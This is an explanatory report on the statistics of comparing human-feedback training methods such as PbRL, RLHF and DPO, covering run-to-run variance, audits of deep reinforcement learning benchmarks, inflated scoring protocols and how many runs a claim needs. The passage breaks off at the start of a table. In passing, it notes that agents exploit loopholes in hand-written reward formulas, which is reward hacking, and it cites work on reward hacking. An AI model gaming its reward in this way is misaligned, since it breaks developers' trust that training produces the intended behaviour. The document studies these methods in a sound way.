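# Statistical rigor in comparisons of human feedback methods

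## Feedback methods and the claims made for them

Learning from human feedback means training a machine learning system on people's judgements of its behaviour, usually choices between two alternatives. The judgements replace the reward function, a formula that normally scores what a reinforcement learning agent does. The agent learns by trial and error to maximise that score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that nobody knows how to write the formula for many tasks, such as those of a household robot, and that agents often exploit loopholes in the formulas people do write. A feedback method is a complete procedure for training on judgements, including how it requests and uses them. New methods appear steadily, and nearly every one is published with a comparison in which it beats an older method or needs fewer judgements.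 Such a comparison is a statistical claim because the same method can score quite differently from one run to the next.

The field has two overlapping names. The older, preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), dates from 2011. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at first meant the same thing, and Kaufmann and colleagues treat it as the broader term. This report follows the two research communities in using PbRL for agents that learn from choices between pairs of behaviours, mostly in simulated control tasks, and RLHF for language models.

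### The loop in preference-based reinforcement learning

The modern form of PbRL comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. It runs as a cycle:

1. The agent acts in the simulator, following its policy, the network that chooses its actions.
2. Software cuts the recorded behaviour into clips of one or two seconds and selects pairs of them.
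3. A rater watches each pair and picks the better clip, calls a tie, or declines to compare.
4. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict the choices collected so far.
5. The agent trains on the predicted reward with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. Its behaviour changes, which supplies new clips.

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models (three by default) and sent the rater the pairs on which the models' predictions varied most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

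Step 4 needs a link between rewards, which are numbers, and choices. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model. Write $\hat R(c)$ for the predicted reward summed over all the time steps of clip $c$. The predicted probability that the rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

$$\hat P(c_1 \succ c_2) = \frac{e^{\hat R(c_1)}}{e^{\hat R(c_1)} + e^{\hat R(c_2)}} = \sigma\big(\hat R(c_1) - \hat R(c_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

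Only the difference between the two sums matters. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the collected labels,

$$L = -\sum \Big[\mu_1 \log \hat P(c_1 \succ c_2) + \mu_2 \log \hat P(c_2 \succ c_1)\Big],$$

where $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$ is $(1,0)$ if the rater chose clip 1, $(0,1)$ for clip 2 and $(½,½)$ for a tie. Suppose the model gives clip 1 a total of 3 and clip 2 a total of 2. It predicts a 73% chance that the rater prefers clip 1. If the rater does, the loss on that pair is 0.31; if not, it is 1.31. With a difference of 5 in place of 1, a contrary label would cost about 5. So a slip of the rater's finger on an easy pair pulls hard on the reward model, and Christiano and colleagues softened this by assuming a 10% chance that any answer is random.

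Labels have to keep arriving while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the start, the agents performed poorly. In the video game Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so they played endless rallies.

Most PbRL experiments replace the person with a simulated rater, a program that knows the task's true reward and prefers whichever clip earned more of it. This makes labels nearly free, and the true reward can also be used to score the finished agent. In the 2017 experiments, training on 700 human labels nearly matched training on the true reward in eight simulated robotics tasks. The simulated-rater curves there average five runs (three for the Atari games), while every human-label curve is a single run. Progress on one robotics task, Hopper, was irregular because a contractor departed from the usual labelling schedule, and a single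 run is not enough to separate the method's effect from the contractor's. The paper also notes that training on learned rewards tended to be less stable and more variable than training on the true reward.

The usual baseline for newer PbRL methods is PEBBLE (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021). A PEBBLE agent first explores without labels, earning an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states, so that the first clips show the rater varied behaviour. It then learns with soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that reuses old experience, and recomputes the reward of every stored step whenever the reward model changes. Many later methods keep this design and change one part of it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) sorts PEBBLE's successors by whether they aim to use fewer labels, handle noisy labels or handle ties.

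### Language models and direct preference optimisation

For language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes three steps: train a model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human preferences between answers, then optimise the language model against that reward model. This process is now one part of post-training, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

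The reward model uses the Bradley-Terry loss again. The last step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big],$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $r$ the learned reward, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The KL term measures how far the two have drifted apart, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

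Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate reward model. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, show, the best policy for the objective above has a known form, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

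The term $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, which is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, and Bradley-Terry only looks at the difference between two answers to one prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss on the language model itself. Write $h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of answer $y$. With $y_w$ the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

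$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big].$$

If training has raised the log-probability of the preferred answer by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the argument of $\sigma$ is $0.1 \times 5 = 0.5$, and the DPO loss on that pair is 0.47. Standard DPO learns from a fixed set of labelled pairs, so the model's behaviour during training does not affect what raters see.

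### Three kinds of claim

"Better" in this literature can mean higher final performance, equal performance with fewer labels, or robustness to wrong labels. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another.

To support a claim of higher final performance, researchers train both methods on the same labels and compare their final scores. Rafailov and colleagues made this kind of claim for DPO, reporting that it controlled the sentiment of generated text better than RLHF with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Many variants of the DPO loss followed, with claims of their own. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) trained a set of these variants in one pipeline and tuned each. All performed about as well as DPO or worse.

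PEBBLE's main claim is feedback efficiency, meaning that it needs fewer labels. With 1,400 labels from a simulated rater, it matched SAC trained on the true reward on three locomotion tasks. The older loop, which Lee and colleagues rebuilt with PPO, did not match PPO trained on the true reward, even with up to 2,100 labels. Each method was therefore measured against a different baseline, and the comparison changed both the reinforcement learning algorithm and the way labels were used. Adding PEBBLE's exploration phase to the older loop improved it on two of the three tasks, so part of the gain transfers to that loop.

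Readers can easily mistake "sample efficiency" for label savings. *UBP2* (Nabail, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 76.1% over ten robotic manipulation tasks, against 61.6% and 60.8% for two earlier PbRL methods, MRN and RUNE. These figures are averaged over all of training, so early performance counts as much as final performance, and the method mainly saves simulator steps. The test with fewer labels covers two tasks.

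Robustness is a claim about how performance changes as labels get worse, so *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning, measures it separately from performance at a fixed label budget. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) adds a filter to PEBBLE to discard labels that disagree too strongly with the reward model's predictions and reverse those that disagree most. Over ten runs per task, with a simulated rater that flips a set share of its answers, RIME clearly beat PEBBLE on most of six tasks and tied on one. However, Cheng and colleagues gave every method more labels at the higher error rates. This is fair between methods, but it makes performance appear to decline less as errors increase than it would with a fixed budget. On the Walker task, RIME scored 909 with 500 labels at a 10% error rate. At a 30% error rate, it scored 741 with 1,000 labels and 493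 with 500.

The kind of error also matters. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, tied mistakes to the content of the clips, for example by making the rater err more often on clips that look alike. They compared RIME with three methods that have no filter and found that RIME was not consistently the best in 94% of cases on the Cheetah task, 63% on Walker and 56% on Quadruped. If all four methods were equally good, each would miss first place 75% of the time, so only the Cheetah figure counts against RIME. Robustness claims now often come with a significance test. Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025), in *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, report improvements over baselines at p < 0.01 on data with varying error rates. Such a test measures whether a method scores higher on noisy data, but a method can score higher at every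 error rate and still lose as much as its rivals when the labels get worse.

### Where randomness enters

A run is one complete, independent execution of a method, from initialisation and label collection to the final score. Two runs of identical code differ for several reasons:

- Initialisation: the policy and the reward models start from random weights.
- Exploration: the agent tries actions partly at random, often from random starting positions.
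- Queries: chance affects which clips become candidates and which pairs the rater sees.
- Labels: people slip and disagree, and an error-prone simulated rater flips a random subset of its answers.
- Data order: training draws small random batches.
- Hardware: parallel processors may add the same numbers in a different order, and training can amplify the tiny rounding differences that result.
- Evaluation: the score comes from a limited number of test episodes or, for language models, from a sample of prompts, answers and verdicts.

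In preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL), these sources of randomness compound. Different starting weights lead to different behaviour, which produces different clips, different labels and a different learned reward. DPO on a fixed dataset doesn't explore or make queries during training, but the dataset is itself one sample of prompts, answers and raters.

A seed is the number that starts a random generator, and a new seed produces a new run only if it affects all of these sources. Experimenters sometimes hold some of them fixed on purpose. The noise experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels while keeping the initialisation, the stream of comparisons and the evaluation sets the same for each model size. This isolates the effect of the noise but doesn't measure how much the result would vary with new initialisations.

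### The statistical vocabulary, on one example

Suppose an old method and a new one each have five runs on a task. The old method's success rates are 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80%, and the new one's are 50, 55, 70, 85 and 90%.

The mean is the sum of the scores divided by their number, which gives 60 for the old method and 70 for the new. The standard deviation describes how widely single runs scatter. It is calculated by squaring each run's distance from the mean, adding the squares, dividing by one less than the number of runs and taking the square root, which gives 15.8 points for the old method and 17.7 for the new. The standard error describes how uncertain the mean is. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, which gives 7.1 and 7.9 points. More runs shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation about the same.

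The new method leads by 10 points, and the standard error of that lead is $\sqrt{7.1^2 + 7.9^2} \approx 10.6$. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. For samples this small, the interval extends about 2.3 standard errors either side of the lead, from roughly −14 to +34 points. Zero is well inside this interval, so these ten runs don't show which method is better.

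A false positive is a finding of a difference where none exists. Experimenters who report a difference only when the 95% interval excludes zero will make this mistake in about 5% of comparisons where the methods are truly equal. A false negative is the failure to find a real difference. Power is the probability of detecting a real difference of a stated size. If the new method's true advantage were 10 points and runs varied as much as they do here, five runs of each method would detect it about one time in seven. The other six times, the experiment would produce a false negative, which a careless author could report as the new method "matching" the old one.

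Published error bars also need careful reading. The bands in the PEBBLE and RIME learning curves show standard deviations, while Nabail and colleagues report standard errors, which for ten runs are about a third the size of the standard deviation. In their results table, each score is an average over all of training, but the standard error beside it comes only from the final evaluation, so it does not measure the score's uncertainty.

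PbRL results often vary as much between runs as those in the invented example. In one of Cheng and colleagues' comparisons, which used an error-free simulated rater, MRN averaged 67% success on a hammering task and PEBBLE averaged 37%, over five runs each, with standard deviations of 40 and 45 points. The 30-point gap has a standard error of about 27 points, so the result is compatible with no difference between the methods.

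## What audits of deep reinforcement learning found

Leads as uncertain as MRN's on the hammering task are not unusual in deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks. Between 2017 and 2021, several groups of researchers measured how much luck in individual runs had affected the field's published rankings. They used tasks with a known reward, where an extra run takes only computing time. PbRL uses the same algorithms on many of the same simulated tasks, so these audits are a reasonable starting point for estimating how much its scores should vary. However, a PbRL agent also has to learn its reward, which complicates the comparison.

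### One algorithm that looked like two

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues ran TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged the learning curves in each group. The two averages were so far apart that they looked like results from two different methods. Five runs was common at the time, and Henderson and colleagues cite papers that used fewer or reported only the best few of a larger set.

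"Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters" supported its comparison of two groups of five runs with a t-test. This test divides the gap between two means by its standard error to get t, then converts t into a p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both groups came from the same source. The paper applied the test throughout training and averaged the results, which gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. This calculation is unsound because neighbouring points on a learning curve come from the same agent moments apart, so they are not independent evidence, and because an average of many t-values doesn't follow the distribution used to convert t into p. The two averages are also inconsistent with each other, since t = −9.09 in an ordinary test of five runs against five would give a p-value of about 0.00002.

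The choice of split also matters. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so a striking split is easy to find unless the rule for choosing it is fixed in advance. If scores are normally distributed, the best five of ten will beat the worst five by about 1.5 standard deviations on average. So the experiment shows that a five-run average can mislead badly, but not how often it does.

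Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, got a false positive from a properly conducted test. They compared "Algo1" with "Algo2" on HalfCheetah, using five runs of each, but both were the same implementation of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous control. They measured each run by its average return over the last 100 evaluation episodes. Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal spread between groups, gave p = 0.031, so Algo1 appeared significantly better at the usual 5% level. The 95% confidence interval for the difference, 259 to 1,564 points, also excluded zero.

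In their tutorial, Colas and colleagues also measured how often statistical tests report a difference where none exists. They took 42 runs of a single DDPG variant, repeatedly drew two random groups from them, and counted how often a test declared a difference. With five runs per group, Welch's t-test did so slightly more than 5% of the time, close to its nominal rate. A test based on the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by redrawing the runs, did so about 10% of the time. Even at a 5% rate, a researcher who compares two equal methods on ten tasks has a 40% chance of at least one false positive.

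Henderson and colleagues also tested factors other than the seed, using four algorithms (TRPO, PPO, DDPG and ACKTR). On HalfCheetah, PPO scored 2,201 with the default policy network, which has two layers of 64 units, and −1,180 with layers of 400 and 300 units. TRPO with identical settings scored 1,939 in its original code, 834 in a second code library and 205 in a third. The gap between the two PPO scores and the gap between the highest and lowest TRPO scores are each about six standard errors, so chance variation between runs doesn't explain them. Rescaling the reward by a constant could stop DDPG from learning at all. The ranking of algorithms also depended on the task. DDPG outscored TRPO 5,037 to 1,255 on HalfCheetah but lost 1,582 to 3,072 on Walker2d, another simulated walking robot.

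### A hundred runs of five Atari algorithms

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, asked how published results might have differed if researchers had repeated their experiments. They chose Atari 100k, a benchmark that gives an agent 100,000 steps, or two to three hours of play, to learn each of 26 video games. Most published results on it came from three or five runs per game. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms (DER, OTR, DrQ, CURL and SPR) 100 times each on every game. They also ran a variant of DrQ 100 times per game and DER another 100 times, for a total of 18,200 training runs and between 2,400 and 3,600 days of GPU time. They scored each run by its average over 100 test episodes, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is average human play.

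A program then drew a small set of runs for an algorithm, such as five per game, and computed the benchmark's usual summary by averaging the runs within each game and taking the median of the 26 averages. It did this 100,000 times. The resulting medians show how much results would vary if 100,000 research groups had each done the experiment with five runs per game. The spread was wide, and several published medians lay well above or below its centre.

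DER and OTR are both versions of an older algorithm, Rainbow. The published medians, from five runs each, put OTR ahead, but Agarwal and colleagues suggest, based on 100-run data, that DER may be better. They had to rebuild both algorithms because the original code was not available, so part of the change could come from the code rather than the extra runs.

Using few runs also biases the median score across games. For example, an algorithm might always score 0.2 on one game and 0.4 on another, and score 0 or 1 with equal probability on a third. Its true average scores are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, so its true median is 0.4. With one run per game, the median is 0.2 when the third score is 0 and 0.4 when it is 1, so it averages 0.3. With two runs per game it averages 0.35, and the bias shrinks as runs are added. The mean does not have this bias. In the Atari data, the size and direction of the bias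 differed between algorithms. For SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's average lead of 0.08 over the DrQ variant. Comparing medians from different numbers of runs is therefore unfair, but the published medians used five runs for DER, ten for SPR and twenty for CURL.

Agarwal and colleagues found that comparing medians on Atari 100k took 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough. They compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. With medians, it took about 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and about 100 to establish a 10% one. But they also report that two sets of 100 runs of the unaltered algorithm could differ by 20%. This is hard to reconcile with the figure for a 10% improvement, so 100 runs is best read as a minimum. The interquartile mean (IQM),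 the mean of the middle half of all scores, needed far fewer runs.

The Atari data also contain a false negative. SPR's advantage over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but it was with more runs.

### Gains that came from the way of scoring

Some of the published progress on Atari 100k came from differences in scoring, a problem separate from the number of runs. The standard score is an agent's performance at the end of training, but CURL's published score was the highest of ten evaluations made during training. If ten evaluations differed only by independent, normally distributed noise, the highest would on average lie 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER in the same way as CURL, DER scored far above CURL's published figures. Under a common protocol, their data strongly favour DER, which CURL had supposedly overtaken.

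SUNRISE, another method tested on this benchmark, had a more elaborate version of the same problem. Its developers tried eight settings on each game, with three runs each, and reported the best setting for that game. Agarwal and colleagues imitated this by giving DER a dummy setting that did nothing and picking the best of eight identical versions, which raised DER's score enough to account for much of SUNRISE's published lead. If scores are normally distributed and the settings make no difference, the best of eight three-run averages is still, on average, about 0.8 of a run's standard deviation above the true mean.

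The flaw in these protocols is harder to notice than a small sample because adding runs doesn't fix it. If each run is scored by its best moment, a hundred runs give a precise estimate of the average best score, which is the wrong quantity to measure.

### The same analysis on other benchmarks

Agarwal and colleagues also reanalysed individual runs collected from other research groups. They compared nine methods on six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, the source of the Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped tasks common in PbRL. Papers had reported that eight of the nine beat at least one of the others. Most of the eight did not consistently rank above the methods they had reportedly beaten, and the 95% intervals overlapped heavily. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that many of the reported improvements are spurious.

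The Control Suite results leave many claimed improvements unsupported, but they do not show that those improvements are false. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference between the methods is significant. If the methods have equal standard errors, this happens whenever the gap between them is about 2.8 to 3.9 standard errors. The researchers recognise this and recommend calculating an interval for the difference.

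"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" (Agarwal et al., 2021) reanalyzed results on Procgen, a set of 16 games that tests how well agents cope with new levels. It reported the "probability of improvement", which is how often a run of the newer method beats a run of the older one, averaged over the games. UCB-DrAC, whose developers had claimed an advantage over a method called PLR, beat it only 40–50% of the time. Several other claimed improvements came out between 50% and 70%, which can still reflect a worthwhile gain. If two methods have normally distributed scores with the same spread, and one method's average is half a standard deviation higher, a run of the better method wins 64% of the time. The UCB-DrAC result is more damaging, because a method that wins less than half the time shows no advantage on this measure.

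Later accounts sometimes misreport these audits. Henderson and colleagues tested four algorithms, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) lists five, including TD3 and SAC, which they did not test. The survey also attributes to Agarwal and colleagues a false-positive rate above 50% for five-run comparisons on Atari 100k, a figure that does not appear in their paper.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

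*Position: Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (Jordan, White and colleagues, 2024) reviews 144 non-theoretical reinforcement learning papers from NeurIPS 2022. Of these, 131 included benchmark comparisons of methods, and 51 included an experiment designed to explain how an algorithm works.

Researchers have changed how they report those comparisons more than how many runs they use. *CIG* (2026), on an exploration method, reports IQMs with bootstrap intervals from five runs and describes this way of reporting as the community's accepted practice. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, measures how precise results are with so few runs. With three runs of each method, it could not resolve the order of the methods. Averaged over tasks, the 95% interval extended 90% of the mean either side at two runs, 40% at three and 22% at five. *CRAX* describes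 the benefit of further runs as small for most tasks, but whether it is small depends on the claim being tested. By the usual formula, 22% at five runs would shrink to about 13% at ten and 8% at twenty, which is enough to distinguish two methods that differ by 20%.

An average over three runs can be nearly meaningless when each run either succeeds or fails. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), a paper on learning algorithms written by language models, gives an example from MountainCar, a task in which a car must rock itself up a hill. Each run of the new algorithm either solved the task, scoring about −130, or failed, scoring exactly −200. Three runs, two of which failed, averaged −178.6, while ten runs of the same program, also with two failures, averaged −144.9. If the true success rate is 80%, three runs will include two or more failures about one time in ten.

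Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times each on 59 simulated control tasks. A standard test found no evidence against a normal distribution in about 32% of the resulting sets of scores. The rest were lopsided or had two peaks. On one pendulum task, about 30% of PPO runs failed and scored near zero. The usual learning curve, with shading one standard deviation around the mean, would not have shown these failures because the shading did not reach their scores.

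Some differences between methods are large enough to be clear despite the variation between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood also ran DQN, the original Atari algorithm, and Rainbow, its successor, 100 times each on five games. Averaged over the games, a poor run of Rainbow (the 5th percentile) scored 49 and an excellent run of DQN (the 95th percentile) scored 28, so a handful of runs would have been enough to rank the two on those games. But Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, compared DQN and Rainbow on several subsets of the Atari games and found that their order could change with the subset. Adding runs can therefore show which method is better only on the chosen tasks. Castro, who also worked on the 2021 audit, now recommends that researchers rely less on aggregate scores and analyse results game by game.

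Repeated training is still rare for language models. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, checked 42 papers in full and found evidence of repeated training runs in ten (one of 15 on reasoning and nine of 27 on agents and related settings). *Focal Reward* (2026) cites cost, the usual explanation, and most of its error bars come from evaluating a trained model several times. *What Broke & Why* (2026) estimates from the spread between its own runs that demonstrating a 5-point gain takes about 16 runs of each method, and a 2-point gain about 99.

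### Supposedly interchangeable code

Later work also supports Henderson and colleagues' finding about code libraries. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) identified 23 papers whose results depend on the assumption that different implementations of an algorithm behave alike. They then trained five popular implementations of PPO on 56 Atari games with the same settings, five runs per game. Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and the original Baselines beat a professional human tester in half their runs, while RLlib and Tianshou did so in fewer than 15%. Tianshou's developers traced their shortfall to a misleading code example of the kind a researcher would copy to get a quick baseline.

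The three good implementations looked equal on average across all the games, but their scores differed significantly on nine. Chance alone would produce about three false positives in 56 tests at the 5% level. Dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, a standard correction, leaves four games: Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull. Hundal and colleagues searched the code for causes and found that Baselines allowed longer episodes. When they imposed the same limit on all three implementations, Baselines' average score on Atlantis fell from 2.09 million to 0.85 million, in line with the others, and the differences on Double Dunk and Tennis disappeared. Two other discrepancies, in how the code limits and averages updates to the network, did not matter. After the fix, only Chopper Command still shows a significant difference at the corrected threshold, with Stable Baselines3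 and CleanRL scoring about six times as much as Baselines.

Castro points to another such default. In Atari games that give the player several lives, a training episode can end at the first lost life or at the end of the game. The choice has a large effect on scores. Dopamine and Gymnasium continue to the end of the game by default, while CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 stop at the first lost life.

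Hundal and colleagues' last experiment is less convincing. They repeated three experiments from a 2017 study by Islam and colleagues on the best settings for DDPG on HalfCheetah, using a different implementation. Two of the three conclusions changed. The largest network no longer beat the second largest, and leaving the reward unscaled no longer beat scaling it. They attribute these changes to the implementation, but they ran each setting only five times and did not rerun the original code, so an unlucky sample in either study could have produced the same changes.

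### What carries over to learned rewards

None of these audits trained agents on a learned reward, but some of their lessons are statistical and also apply to preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL). The uncertainty in an average of five runs depends on the spread between runs, wherever the reward came from. Reporting the best of several scores inflates PbRL results too. Picking the best point in training also usually requires the true reward, which a PbRL method is supposed to do without.

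The findings about code also apply to PbRL, because the agent inside a PbRL method is an ordinary SAC or PPO agent. Methods that change one part of PEBBLE can share its code, which removes most implementation differences. These differences return when researchers reimplement an older method as a baseline, as Lee and colleagues did with the 2017 loop.

The effect of reward scale probably carries over to rewards learned from human feedback, and may be worse there. Suppose a simulated rater makes no mistakes and the reward model ranks every labelled pair correctly. Doubling all the predicted rewards then lowers the Bradley-Terry loss on every pair, so the labels alone do not fix the scale. The scale also depends on how long the reward model trains and how the code limits or rescales its output, so the agent could receive rewards of quite different sizes in two runs or two implementations. Henderson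 and colleagues found that DDPG was sensitive to reward scale, but they did not test SAC.

Estimates of how much PbRL scores vary between runs are mostly presumption. One starting point is the variation in SAC, the algorithm inside PEBBLE. In Tanaka and Mahmood's results on 21 Control Suite tasks, the gap between SAC's 5th- and 95th-percentile runs at the end of training averaged a quarter of the maximum score. PbRL probably has a wider spread, because its queries, labels and reward models add randomness. Christiano and colleagues observed a wider spread, though from few runs. On some tasks the spread could be narrower, because a learned reward can guide an agent more smoothly than the true one and so rescue runs that would otherwise fail. The large standard deviations on the hammering task are consistent with a mixture of runs that solve the task and runs that don't, but confirming this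 would require the individual scores.

The figure of 50 to 100 runs should not be applied to PbRL, because it is for the median of 26 very different Atari games, while PbRL papers mostly report means on a few separate tasks. A more serious gap is that none of these audits has an equivalent of the label budget. With fewer labels, each reward model depends more on which pairs the rater happened to see, so scores should vary more between runs. If they do, they are least reliable at the small budgets where researchers make their claims about feedback efficiency.

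## Stating the claim and counting independent runs

"Method A beats method B" is too vague to test. A might lead with 200 labels and trail with 2,000, or learn faster and finish lower. Before deciding how many runs they need, experimenters have to turn the claim into a number they can estimate:

$$\Delta(b,t) = \mathbb{E}\big[S_A(b,t)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[S_B(b,t)\big].$$

Here $S_A(b,t)$ is the score of one run of method A with a budget of $b$ labels, measured after $t$ training steps. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tasks, raters and runs, and the claim should include the population each is drawn from.

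If the claim is about six named tasks, $\Delta$ is the average over those six, and the choice of tasks adds no uncertainty. If it is about robotic manipulation in general, the six tasks are a sample, and much of the uncertainty may come from which tasks were chosen. Similarly, ten runs on labels from one rater support a claim about learning from that rater, not about learning from raters in general.

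The claim should include the label budget because a lead can shrink as the amount of data grows. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) compares the language models BERT and XLM-RoBERTa over 50 seeds. BERT's lead after training on 3,000 examples was a fifth of its lead after 1,000. Both leads were statistically significant, so "BERT is better" would be true at either training size but would be a poor guide to how much the difference matters.

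Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) point out in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* that a score taken while the learning curve is still rising measures early learning, not final performance. The unit used to measure time also matters. In their example, one agent explores for 9,999 steps in its first episode while another finds the goal in 100. Plotted by episode, the first agent can look like the faster learner, although it has had about a hundred times the experience. PbRL has two such units, labels and simulator steps, and a claim should specify both.

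A testable version might be: "New runs of A have a higher average success rate than new runs of B on these six tasks after one million simulator steps, given 500 labels from a simulated rater that errs 10% of the time."

### Two trained models or two training methods

This is a claim about methods because it refers to "new runs". Patterson and colleagues call a single learner an agent and the procedure that produces agents an algorithm, and they compare the two to a laboratory rat and its subspecies. Timing one rat in a maze a hundred times gives a precise figure for that rat but little information about how much other rats of its subspecies vary.

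A company choosing which of two finished models to release can test both on many prompts and ignore how they might have turned out if trained again. A researcher who recommends a feedback method is predicting the results other people will get from future training runs.

*Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* (2026) compares language models fine-tuned on Nepali in the Latin alphabet, using chrF++, a measure of character overlap with a reference text. Compared item by item, Gemma-2-2B scored clearly below two other small models. Intervals based on the spread between training seeds did not separate any of the models on chrF++. The same data therefore show that the finished Gemma model was worse on this kind of text, but leave open whether retraining all the models might change the order.

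Readers should also check what a paper means by "three seeds". In *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process images and text, it means running one trained model three times. Its scores had a standard deviation below 0.5 points on all five tasks measured, which is unsurprising for a model set to pick the most probable word each time. The paper warns that this figure cannot show whether two models differ, because the test items never change. The figure also cannot show whether two training methods differ, because all three runs used the same trained model.

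### Repeated measurements within one run

Every test episode in a run measures the same policy, so a lucky draw of starting weights or labels affects all of them. More episodes give a better estimate of how good that policy is, but they don't remove the uncertainty about the method.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for this situation. They apply it to judges who share errors, but it works equally well for prompts answered by one model. If $J$ measurements have equal variance and an average pairwise correlation of $\rho$, their mean is only as precise as the mean of

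$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1+(J-1)\rho}$$

independent measurements. With a correlation of just 0.01 between answers from the same run, 1,000 prompts are worth 91 independent ones, and no number of prompts can be worth more than 100.

In control tasks, the correlation between test episodes from the same run is often far higher. Suppose a method's success rate averages 60% across runs, with a standard deviation of 40 points, about what MRN had on the hammering task. With five runs, the standard error of the method's average is 18.3 points if each run is tested on ten episodes and 17.9 points if each is tested on a hundred.

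Extra episodes also can't reveal a kind of failure that none of the runs had. Patterson and colleagues found that about 5% of runs of DQN did very badly on a small navigation task called PuddleWorld. At that rate, ten runs will include no such failure about 60% of the time, however thoroughly the experimenter tests the agents.

Labels within a run are part of the treatment. A run with 1,400 labels yields one reward model, one policy and one score. Using 2,800 labels instead changes $b$, and therefore the quantity under study, so it doesn't measure the original quantity more precisely.

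The safe procedure is to reduce each run to one score before doing any statistics. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) does this by averaging each run's test episodes, which number from 10 to 260 depending on the environment.

### A formula for the uncertainty

Suppose each method has $n$ independent runs, and every run answers the same $k$ test items once. The variance of the estimated difference, which is the square of its standard error, is

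$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\Delta) = \frac{2V_{\text{run}}}{n} + \frac{V_{\text{item}}}{k} + \frac{2V_{\text{res}}}{nk}.$$

$V_{\text{run}}$ is the variance in true average score between runs of one method. The formula has a 2 because both methods have runs, and it assumes equal variances for simplicity. $V_{\text{item}}$ is the variance across items in the gap between the methods, since A may be better on some prompts and worse on others. $V_{\text{res}}$ is the remaining variance, such as randomness in a single sampled answer or an effect specific to one run on one prompt.

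Adding runs shrinks the run term, adding items shrinks the item term, and either one shrinks the residual. Asking each model the same question several times reduces only the part of the residual that comes from sampling answers. If every run has its own test episodes, as is usual in control tasks, the item term merges into the residual.

This example uses invented values for two language-model methods, scored by the percentage of prompts they get right. The standard deviations are 4 points between runs, 20 points across prompts for the gap between methods, and 40 points for the residual. The corresponding variances are 16, 400 and 1,600.

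| Runs per method | Prompts | Run term | Item term | Residual term | Standard error (points) |
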